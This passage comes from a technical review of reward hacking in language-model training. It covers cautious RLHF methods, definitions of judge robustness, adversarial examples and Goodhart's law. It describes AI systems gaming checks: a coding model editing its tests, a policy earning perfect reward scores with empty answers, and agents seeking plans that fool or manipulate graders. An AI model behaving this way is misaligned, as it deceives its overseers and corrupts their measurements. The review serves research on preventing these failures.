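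The remaining loss is target error if the evaluators' job is to apply the rubric. If their job is to judge overall quality, the loss is instead a fault in the judge, which includes the rubric. Either way, the fix is to change the rubric or add to it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, proposes adding an objective for precision to rubric-based training.

### Do the theorems' assumptions hold in practice?

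Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, but nobody needs to worry that training will miss it. The definition also ignores the size of the loss. Suppose that the proxy score is within ε of the intended value for every policy. Let π_P be the policy with the highest proxy score and π_V the one with the highest intended value. Then

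V(π_P) ≥ P(π_P) − ε ≥ P(π_V) − ε ≥ V(π_V) − 2ε.

Fully optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true reward, even though the proxy is almost certainly hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from.

The proxy's error has to be small for every policy, including those no one has seen yet. An error that looks small in one situation can add up if a policy can stay in that situation. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy is correct except that it rewards an intermediate step one-twentieth as much as the final goal. Reaching the goal is followed by a very long wait, so the policy that scores best on the proxy stays at the intermediate step forever.

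Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that optimization continues to its limit, but real training stops earlier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods with a single setting for optimization strength, true reward changes direction at most once as the setting increases. If it rises at first, developers can in principle stop at the peak if they can detect it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign and that designers could usually fix it by changing the objective. In their model, a fixed objective based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe when the agent is capable enough, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Without that limit, designers could avoid catastrophe only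 by supplying an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Incomplete objectives may therefore be tolerable now but become less so as optimizers improve.

The assumption of strict trade-offs is more open to doubt. A NeurIPS referee complained that too much depended on requiring both utility and resource use to rise with every attribute. Real qualities often improve together. For instance, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding one may help the other.

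Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, drop the assumption of unlimited optimization. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what it has absorbed of the designers' real priorities. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into the unmeasured qualities than is ideal, and typically less. Correlations between qualities weaken this effect but do not remove it unless the measured qualities fully determine the others.

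Wang and Huang call reward hacking inevitable on this basis, but their result only shows that the outcome is worse than the best possible one, and the difference can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one. If the agent gives the evaluation and the real priorities equal weight, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and total value is only about 5% below the maximum. A larger effort budget would also improve both qualities, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model further optimization drives the unmeasured one towards its minimum.

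Much therefore depends on whether training expands what a model can do or mainly shifts its answers towards what the judge measures. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, only five passes through the training data shifted the answers so far that they became less correct, less relevant and much less concise than the original model's.

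## The view that training should not depend on a robust judge

A third view is that a system is badly designed if it works only when nothing can fool its judge. Its supporters expect judges to remain fallible. Some hope to build agents that care about the task itself and not about high scores. Others still train agents on the judge's scores, but more cautiously where the judge is likely to be wrong.

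### Agents that value the task

Some alignment researchers have argued since 2022 that an AI should not aim for a high evaluation. If an AI proposes plans only to get a high score from a grader, a plan that fools the grader is as good to it as a plan that works, and a more capable AI will find more plans that fool the grader. Even if the task is as simple as making diamonds or moving a single strawberry, the grader must be right about every plan the AI can think of, including plans to manipulate whoever does the grading. These researchers doubt that anyone can build such a grader.

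Proponents of this view illustrate the alternative with two children whose mothers want them to work hard at school. One child comes to care about working hard, and the other only about what his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But suppose the second child's mother has a crush on the gym teacher and so rates any plan involving the teacher a little too highly. As that child gets cleverer, he spends less time working and more time near the gym. The first child has no reason to look for errors in his mother's ratings.

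The argument draws on the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest-rated of n options to be one whose rating is too high. This bias grows with n. A person choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but the mistake is usually small. The bias is greatest for an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest rating. An agent that values diamonds can avoid most of it because it also decides what to think about. It can predict that searching for plans that confuse its own idea of a diamond would produce few diamonds, so it works on better ways of making them.

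On this account, values do not need to be robust, because they consist of many learned tendencies that each influence decisions in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets may reach for any in sight, plan to get some when hungry and salivate on hearing the word. Without the last tendency, that person would still like sweets. If an agent instead searches for the plan that a grader scores highest, a small gap in the grader's rules can ruin the result.

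Critics replied that this only hides the conflict. If the AI and its developers have different ideas of what a diamond is, the AI may do something it considers an inventive way to make diamonds but they consider an exploit. Similarly, a child taught to value hard work might learn to value difficulty instead, and take harder and harder courses while getting worse grades. The argument's proponents answered that values need not be exact. They thought an AI with a particular person's current values would do about as well as one with the values that person would hold after long reflection. The critics thought perfectly instilled values were as unrealistic as a perfect grader, and did not find it obvious which approach would work better in practice.

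Critics also questioned the distinction itself, because a planner the proponents had sketched looked to them like an agent searching for a high output from its own evaluator. The planner starts with an empty plan, samples five changes, adopts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The proponents clarified that they did not object to using evaluations to choose between plans, but to agents for which the evaluation is the main or only goal, such as one that wants nothing except human approval. The remaining disagreement was largely about which kind of agent would be harder to make safe.

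The argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, so it does not directly address overoptimization during training, which happens whether or not a high score is the model's goal. The proponents propose rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, but if the judge often rewards something else at that stage, the model may learn to value something other than diamonds. Their approach would still make judging much easier, because the judge would have to be right about what the model does early in training rather than about every plan a highly capable agent could devise.

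### Training that tolerates mistakes

Gleave considers robustness largely intractable and shares FAR.AI's preference for methods that tolerate a vulnerable judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of iterated distillation and amplification (imitation with repeated amplification). In the best case, developers could make the optimization explicitly avoid inputs that might be adversarial.

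Gleave has also suggested a change to ordinary training with human feedback. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, ask people to rate its outputs and retrain the reward model on those ratings. They would then discard the policy and train again from the last checkpoint, repeating the process until people approve of the result. The reward model would learn from each exploit, but training would never have rewarded the policy they keep for using one. Gleave expected this to need much more human feedback, and proposed using the extra amount needed to measure how severe the judge's weakness is. Greenblatt, who thought the main problem with exploits was that they increase the amount of human feedback needed, doubted that the scheme had any important safety benefit.

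Other researchers see the exploitation of a learned judge as an ordinary failure to generalize under optimization. The judge learned from a limited set of examples, and training moves the policy towards outputs unlike them, where the judge makes mistakes. The policy exploits these mistakes because it is trained to maximize the judge's score.

On this account, some exploits resemble overfitting, such as an exact sequence of moves that triggers a bug in a video game. Larger models and more varied training should make these less common. Other exploits are simple and work on many tasks. For example, a coding model can learn to edit the tests its program must pass, which may be easier than learning to program. Keeping the policy close to its starting point can keep it from adopting such a strategy, but the restriction has to tighten as models improve.

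The judge learns from a limited number of human verdicts, while the policy can train on as many of the judge's scores as developers have the compute to generate. Training the judge and the policy against each other adds no human verdicts, so it does not fix the underlying lack of information. When a score is uncertain, developers can keep optimizing it, gather more information or stop. Standard training keeps optimizing because it treats the score as certain.

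*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes the opposite position, that overoptimization is a measurement problem and not a generalization problem. It points out that the policy's scores also improve on validation data. The policy can generalize well at earning high scores while the judge generalizes badly to the policy's new outputs, so both descriptions can be right. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how well the judge generalizes. They collected responses that policies produced during training and separated those containing any token (a word or piece of a word) that the reward model's training data did not support at that point in the text. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, about the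 same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of comparisons between unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Target error is a measurement problem, but these results are good evidence that judge error is often a generalization failure.

### Optimizing a score cautiously

The KL penalty, the usual precaution, discourages every large departure from the starting policy, whether or not the judge is reliable there. Newer methods are meant to limit optimization only where the judge is likely to be wrong.

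**Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).** Dai and colleagues gave the reward model a second output, which estimates the probability β that a given token would come next in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, a value function Q estimates the eventual reward from adding token a to the text so far, s. BSPO changes it to

Q(s, a) = the usual estimate if β(a|s) > 0, and the lowest possible value otherwise.

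The policy therefore learns to avoid text unlike the reward model's training data, but it can still move far from its starting point while producing text similar to that data. The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising for all three proxy sizes, while most of the five alternatives eventually lost quality. The method assumes that the reward model is accurate on text similar to its training data.

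**Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO).** A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum, φ·e, where e is a list of features that the network has computed from the response and φ is a list of weights. When the training data rarely varies some combination of features, many different weights would fit it almost equally well. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, train the policy against the least favourable weights within a plausible range. Let g be the policy's average features minus those of a set of acceptable reference responses. The policy's worst-case lead over the references is then

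φ·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where M summarizes the features of the training responses and b sets the width of the range. The first term is the ordinary lead. The second is a penalty that grows when the policy differs from the references in ways the training data barely covers. AdvPO needs only one reward model, whereas penalties based on disagreement within an ensemble need several. Its theoretical justification assumes an infinitely wide network. In tests on dialogue and summarization, Zhang and colleagues found that AdvPO improved on standard training, according to evaluations that involved human assessors.

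*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model and leaves the policy's training unchanged. The method repeatedly samples 64 summaries, picks the highest-scoring one and adjusts the reward model to lower its score relative to a reference summary. The reward model must also keep predicting the human choices in its original data, so a summary keeps a high score only if those choices support it. Unlike adversarial training, this requires no correct label for each exploit, because the method treats high scores as overestimates by default.

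Xu and colleagues tested this with 1-billion-parameter models, using a larger language model to compare the models' summaries with human ones. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward model won 40.8% of comparisons, against 7.2% for a policy trained on the ordinary one. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model raised its result to 40.2%, so pessimism prevented a collapse but hardly improved on the usual KL penalty. Pessimism had a larger advantage on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3% against 91.8% for the KL penalty. The pessimistic summarization policy had a KL divergence of 114 from its starting policy, compared with 9 for the policy trained with the penalty, so moving far from the starting policy is not harmful in itself.

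**Sign-certified policy optimization (SignCert-PO).** A common form of reinforcement learning samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the reward model's final weights would have to move to reverse the sign of the advantage A:

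Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's features and h̄ is the average for the group. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. Suppose that two responses both score 0.5 above average, but one lies 1 unit from the group's average features and the other 5 units. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training encourages the first response less strongly than usual and discourages the second.

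### What caution costs

Ono and colleagues compared three of these methods with ordinary reinforcement learning, using gold models to judge how often each policy's output beat a human-written reference. The table gives these win rates, in percent, for summarization and for AlpacaFarm, a test of following instructions.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
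| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

The cautious methods helped most where ordinary training did badly. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both policies worse than before, and all three methods reduced or reversed the loss. But caution could also reduce the gains where ordinary training worked well. BSPO lost about half of ordinary training's improvement on the largest summarization model, and AdvPO fell nearly nine points short of ordinary training on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some of these figures come from a single run, including all of BSPO's except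 those for the two smallest summarization models.

SignCert-PO had the best record. On the smallest summarization model, its final gold score was higher than the peak of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would not have matched it. However, it still needed a KL penalty, and its gold score also collapsed when that penalty was very weak. Its advantage shrank as the reward model received more comparisons. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold win rate, which developers cannot measure without a gold model. Developers who have to guess how cautious to be should expect smaller gains.

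These four methods mainly limit the damage from judge error. They check for signs that the judge's training data does not support a score, so they will accept high scores for any kind of mistake that the evaluators regularly approved.

*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee that also covers target error, because it compares the proxy directly with the true reward. It assumes that the two have a correlation r greater than zero over the behaviour of a base policy, usually the policy before optimization. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive much as people do. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A simple bound of this kind, with both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, is

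true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √((1 − r²) · χ²).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation and action. It is the average, over the base policy's behaviour, of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)². With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 at χ² = 6.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.1. If the proxy gain rises to 2.4 and χ² rises to 16, the lower bound falls to −0.48, which no longer guarantees a true gain.

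The paper therefore recommends penalizing χ² instead of the KL divergence between the policies' choices of action. That KL divergence can stay small even when the policies end up in very different situations. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors is another reason not to rely on a KL penalty alone. In all four experimental settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training), penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches gave better true reward. χ² was often better than KL divergence and less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

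The guarantee depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which developers can estimate only with the evaluators they already have. It also weakens as the policy moves away from the base policy's behaviour, so it helps least when the best policy would behave very differently.

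## What it would mean for a judge to be robust

People who disagree about whether robust judges would prevent overoptimization often mean different things by "robust". FAR.AI's evidence from image classifiers mostly concerned tiny changes to ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted proxies to withstand inputs of any form, while Greenblatt asked only that a judge correctly assess what the current policy is likely to write. Researchers who worry about target error want scores to match what the designers intended, and none of the other requirements guarantees that.

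### Four standards

Let y be an output, τ a small tolerance, J the judge's score, H the reference verdict, and V the intended value.

- **Local robustness:** |J(y′) − J(y)| ≤ τ for every natural output y and every y′ within a distance ε of it. Small changes to ordinary outputs barely affect the score.
- **Global robustness:** J(y) − H(y) ≤ τ for every possible y. No input of any kind scores far above the verdict that careful evaluators would give it.
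- **Reachable robustness:** J(y) − H(y) ≤ τ for every y in R, the set of outputs that the optimizer can find.
- **Value robustness:** J(y) − V(y) ≤ τ for every possible y. No input scores far above what it is really worth to the designers.

The last three formulas limit only overrating, because an optimizer selects high-scoring outputs and passes over those the judge underrates. But a judge that gave every output the lowest possible score would meet all four standards, so each must also require that good outputs score well.

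The formulas also assume that J, H and V share a scale. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare outputs. Multiplying all of the judge's scores by ten changes the size of its errors but not which output best-of-n picks. For a judge trained on comparisons, it may be better to restate the standards in terms of order, so that the judge must never rank an output above one the evaluators clearly prefer.

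### Which answer wins

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a proof that contains a mistake, and a judge scores four possible answers. The sound answer points out the mistake. The padded answer does the same with a lot of filler. The flattering answer praises the proof and defends the mistake with a false argument that fools the evaluators. The fourth is gibberish. The table gives invented scores out of 10, first from the original judge and then, for each standard, after a repair that only just meets it, with τ = 0. The reachable column assumes that the optimizer cannot find the gibberish.

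| Answer | H | V | J, original | J, local | J, global | J, reachable | J, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Padded | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering but wrong | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Answer chosen** | | | Gibberish | Gibberish | Flattering | Flattering | Sound |
| **Its intended value** | | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

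Local robustness does not prevent overoptimization. Making the judge locally robust gives the padded answer the same score as the sound one, because the two are close. But the gibberish is not close to anything people write, so it keeps its score of 10 and still gets the highest score.

Global robustness stops the gibberish from winning, but the flattering answer then wins because the evaluators like it too. If they had noticed the false argument, the sound answer would have won. Under this standard, the claim is therefore contested over how far the evaluators' verdicts can be trusted. Reachable robustness raises the same dispute and a second one about how much the optimizer can reach, because the gibberish still scores 10 and a stronger optimizer that finds it will choose it.

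Under value robustness, a robust judge prevents overoptimization by definition. The chosen answer is worth at least its score minus τ, so choosing it loses little as long as the judge also doesn't underrate good answers by much. Value robustness demands less than the unhackability that Skalse and colleagues defined, but it mostly restates the goal. Nobody can measure V directly, so the definition gives developers no method for building such a judge.

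The example also shows that a partial repair can make things worse. With the gibberish out of reach, the original judge would pick the padded answer, worth 5, but the repaired judge picks the flattering one, worth 1, because the padding no longer outscores the flattery. This result depends on the invented numbers, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, a more accurate verifier reduced the loss of quality.

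### Small changes to ordinary inputs

Research on image classifiers has concentrated on local robustness, partly because a barely changed image can keep its original label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe local robustness as a useful and necessary but not sufficient condition, and say that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved.

For text, the natural equivalent of a small change is a rewording that keeps the meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) found that such changes substantially reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one set of difficult chat comparisons. Using this model for alignment also produced better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs obtained with an ordinary reward model. Local robustness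 can therefore be useful, but it guarantees nothing about inputs far from ordinary text.

An image classifier can become almost 100% confident on inputs far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for the many networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Moving far enough in any direction leads into a region that never ends, where the gap between the leading class and the others almost always keeps growing with distance, so the network's confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes inputs of unlimited size, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range, or to text, which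 consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Rephrasing a solution changed the score from one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by only 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also resisted an attack that searched for up to 100 tokens to insert before flawed solutions to raise their scores. But when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against it on competition mathematics, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single line promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

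The policy was probably too weak to solve many of these problems under any judge, since its accuracy peaked at 3–4% in a parallel run with a different reward model. The perfect score for an empty answer is still a clear failure, but whether it is target error or judge error depends on the reference verdict. The reward model is meant to find the first wrong step, and the empty answer contains none. If evaluators are asked whether the text contains an error, the judge is right and the failure is target error, but if they are asked whether the text solves the problem, the same score is a large judge error.

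### Ignoring changes that matter

A judge can also be too stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a classifier too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains one number for each class, which together determine the prediction, and many others that do not affect it. They combined the class numbers from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, and ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They found the same fault in a standard network using a different attack.

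Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this to ordinary training, which does not push a network to use every relevant feature once a few predict the label well. Training for local robustness can make the problem worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct answer when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

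One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. The guaranteed classifier matched the human labels on only 12% of the edited images. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the classifier kept the old label even when the image had become a different digit. The team also trained a series of networks to withstand larger and larger changes. Networks that could withstand larger changes matched the human labels on images like these less often.

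Finding a measure of distance that matches human labels is as hard as solving the original classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with human labels if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. Anyone who had such a measure could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. The same difficulty applies to judges, because adding one "not" can reverse medical advice, while a complete rewrite can leave it just as good. A developer who could always tell which texts are equally good could already do most of a judge's job.

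Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off in language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked the models by replacing words with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and by replacing one word with its opposite, which should usually change it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, an early language model.

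| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| Robust to synonyms (SAFER) | 11% | 63% |
| Robust to synonyms (A2T) | 22% | 57% |
| On both synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% |

The method that protected best against synonyms made the model more vulnerable to antonyms. But A2T gave partial protection without increasing that vulnerability, and training on both kinds of change reduced both weaknesses. The trade-off therefore seems to come largely from training a model to ignore some changes without also training it to respond to others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies this idea to reward models by training them on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality, and on pairs labelled as ties, whose differences the reward model should ignore.

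Judges in use also have this fault. Removing the question lowered the average score from Qwen's process reward model by only 0.07, so its scores stay steady under rewording partly because they depend so little on the question. In tests of reward models for robots, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that a model can give consistent scores across paraphrased instructions and still be systematically wrong about how well the robot did.

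### Inputs of any kind

Global robustness compares each score with a human verdict, so it does not require choosing a distance. Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest based on this standard in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Defenders would submit a model that labels an image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would get full access to the model and could submit any image, including slightly altered photographs, rotated ones and images made from scratch. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed on the label and the model confidently gave the other one. A single success would break the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win the main prize.

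The model could abstain on every adversarial image, so it only had to avoid being confidently wrong about strange birds, not recognize them. To rule out models that always abstain, the contest required 80% accuracy on a set of ordinary images. A judge can do something similar by giving low scores to outputs it cannot assess, as pessimistic reward models do. Global robustness is easier to achieve than accuracy on every input, but a judge made robust this way will reject some good outputs that are unusual.

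Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can label almost any such image reliably and agree to exclude the ambiguous ones. Text is rarely this easy to label. When evaluators disagree about an essay or can't check a long technical answer, H is uncertain and nobody can say whether the judge overrated it. Rando and colleagues make a similar point about attacks on language models, where success often depends on subjective human assessment and the range of possible attacks has no clear limit. They add that people still find better attacks than automated searches do. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no exploitable errors.

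### Inputs the optimizer can reach

A judge may not need to withstand every possible input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that security research should start from a realistic threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They listed five possible limits on an attacker:

1. The attacker receives an input and can make only changes that people cannot detect.
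2. The attacker receives an input and can make any change that preserves its content, such as cropping a pirated film.
3. The attacker can create any input that does not look suspicious.
4. The attacker can create any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
5. The attacker can create any input at all.

Most of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed assumed something close to the first limit, but the team could not find a compelling real case that required it. An often-cited example was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car, but someone who wanted to cause a crash could more easily knock the sign over.

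A policy trained against a judge is closest to the last case, because it can in principle write any text. In other ways it is weaker than the attackers in Brown and colleagues' contest, because it usually learns only from the judge's scores, without access to the judge's internals, and it starts from a model that mostly writes ordinary text. But it can receive an enormous number of scores. Reachable robustness accounts for these limits through R, so developers can meet it either by correcting J on the outputs in R or by shrinking R, as a KL penalty does.

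Gilmer and colleagues distinguish proactive defences, which must withstand attacks nobody has tried yet, from reactive ones, which can adapt to attacks already seen. A judge that stays fixed during training needs a proactive defence. Greenblatt's repeated retraining is a reactive defence, which is usually easier. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that when an attack depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed set of attacks to learn. This supports Gleave's doubts about retraining.

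Low average error on ordinary outputs does not ensure reachable robustness. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a judge is exactly right except about one kind of worthless output, which it scores 1 instead of 0. The base model produces such outputs once in 10,000 samples, and everything else scores below 1. The judge's average squared error is 0.0001. Best-of-n picks a worthless output whenever the sample contains one, which happens about 1% of the time for n = 100, 63% for n = 10,000 and 99% for n = 50,000.

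Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem in general. Let e² be the judge's average squared error on outputs from the base model. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error on the outputs it selects is at most n · e², and the average error is at most

√(n · e²).

In the example, this limit is 0.1 for n = 100 but 1, the whole scale, for n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues proved that the loss compared with a good policy grows about this fast for some combinations of base model, judge and true reward. They also designed a more cautious way to select outputs, whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

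Sriraman and Block argue that average squared error is the wrong measure for judges trained on comparisons. They instead measure how often the judge and the true reward disagree about which of two typical outputs is better. If that error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate, a more favourable result than Huang and colleagues'. But best-of-n still overoptimizes at large n, because this measure is also an average over typical outputs. *Correlated Proxies* uses a correlation that is likewise an average over typical outputs.

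Tiwari and colleagues recommend training a policy against a judge before relying on it, in addition to testing the judge on fixed sets of outputs. Doing so would have exposed the empty answers that their rewording test and token attack missed. But this test covers only outputs that the policy could reach, and a stronger policy or a longer run may find others.

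## Which forms of Goodhart's law survive a perfectly robust proxy

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A regularity can collapse for several reasons, and making a judge robust removes only some of them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four forms:

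- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors in the proxy.
- **Extremal:** selection leads into a region where the usual relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals takes advantage of the proxy.

These forms often occur together, and they go beyond what Goodhart originally described.

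A value-robust judge overrates nothing, so it rules out all four forms more or less by definition. A more informative assumption is that the judge gives every output exactly the score that careful evaluators would give it, so that J = H. The only remaining error is then target error, H − V, and each form survives only if target error alone can produce it.

### Selecting for noise

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V the intended value and X random noise. An output with a very high score probably has high value, but it probably also has an error that raised its score. Even careful evaluators introduce such errors. For instance, an evaluator comparing two holiday plans cannot know which one a particular user would enjoy more.

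Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². To find the average value of outputs that score u, choose a number k for which V − kU is uncorrelated with U. Their covariance is σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero when

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

For jointly normal quantities, zero correlation implies independence. The average of V − kU is therefore zero whatever the value of U, and so

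E[V | U = u] = k · u.

If both variances are 1, k is 1/2. The score has a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-1,000 therefore picks an output with a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The table gives the same calculation for other values of n, along with the value of the output a perfect judge would pick.

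| n | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Value of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Noise removes about 29% of the possible gain at every n, but the true value keeps rising as n increases. If the judge also added random errors with a variance of 1, the best-of-1,000 winner would have a true value of 1.9. In this model, perfect robustness raises the result from 1.9 to 2.3, and having perfect evaluators as well would raise it to 3.2.

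*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. When all scores are equally noisy, the correction multiplies each one by k, which removes the overestimate but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. With V as above, a score of 4 with a noise variance of 1 implies an average value of 2, while a score of 3 with a noise variance of 0.25 implies 2.4, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

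Evaluators' errors may also be related to the value of what they assess. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allowed for this. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When all the distributions are normal, outputs that score above a high threshold m have an average value of about

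(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the value, so if the two are positively correlated on ordinary outputs, stronger selection keeps increasing the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the very highest scores, the proxy becomes almost useless for telling better outputs from worse ones, but the selected group as a whole keeps improving.

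With normal distributions, the regressional form shrinks gains but does not reverse them. Gao and colleagues likewise concluded that this kind of noise might explain why the gold score in their experiments at first rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it later fell.

### When errors have heavy tails

One possible explanation is that some errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose half of all outputs are worth 1, the other half are worth 0, and each score is the output's value plus independent noise. The noise is standard normal, exponential (it exceeds x with probability e^(−x)) or a power law (it exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1). For each kind of noise, the table shows the percentage of outputs scoring above a threshold that are worth 1.

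| Threshold | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 89 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 66 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 58 |
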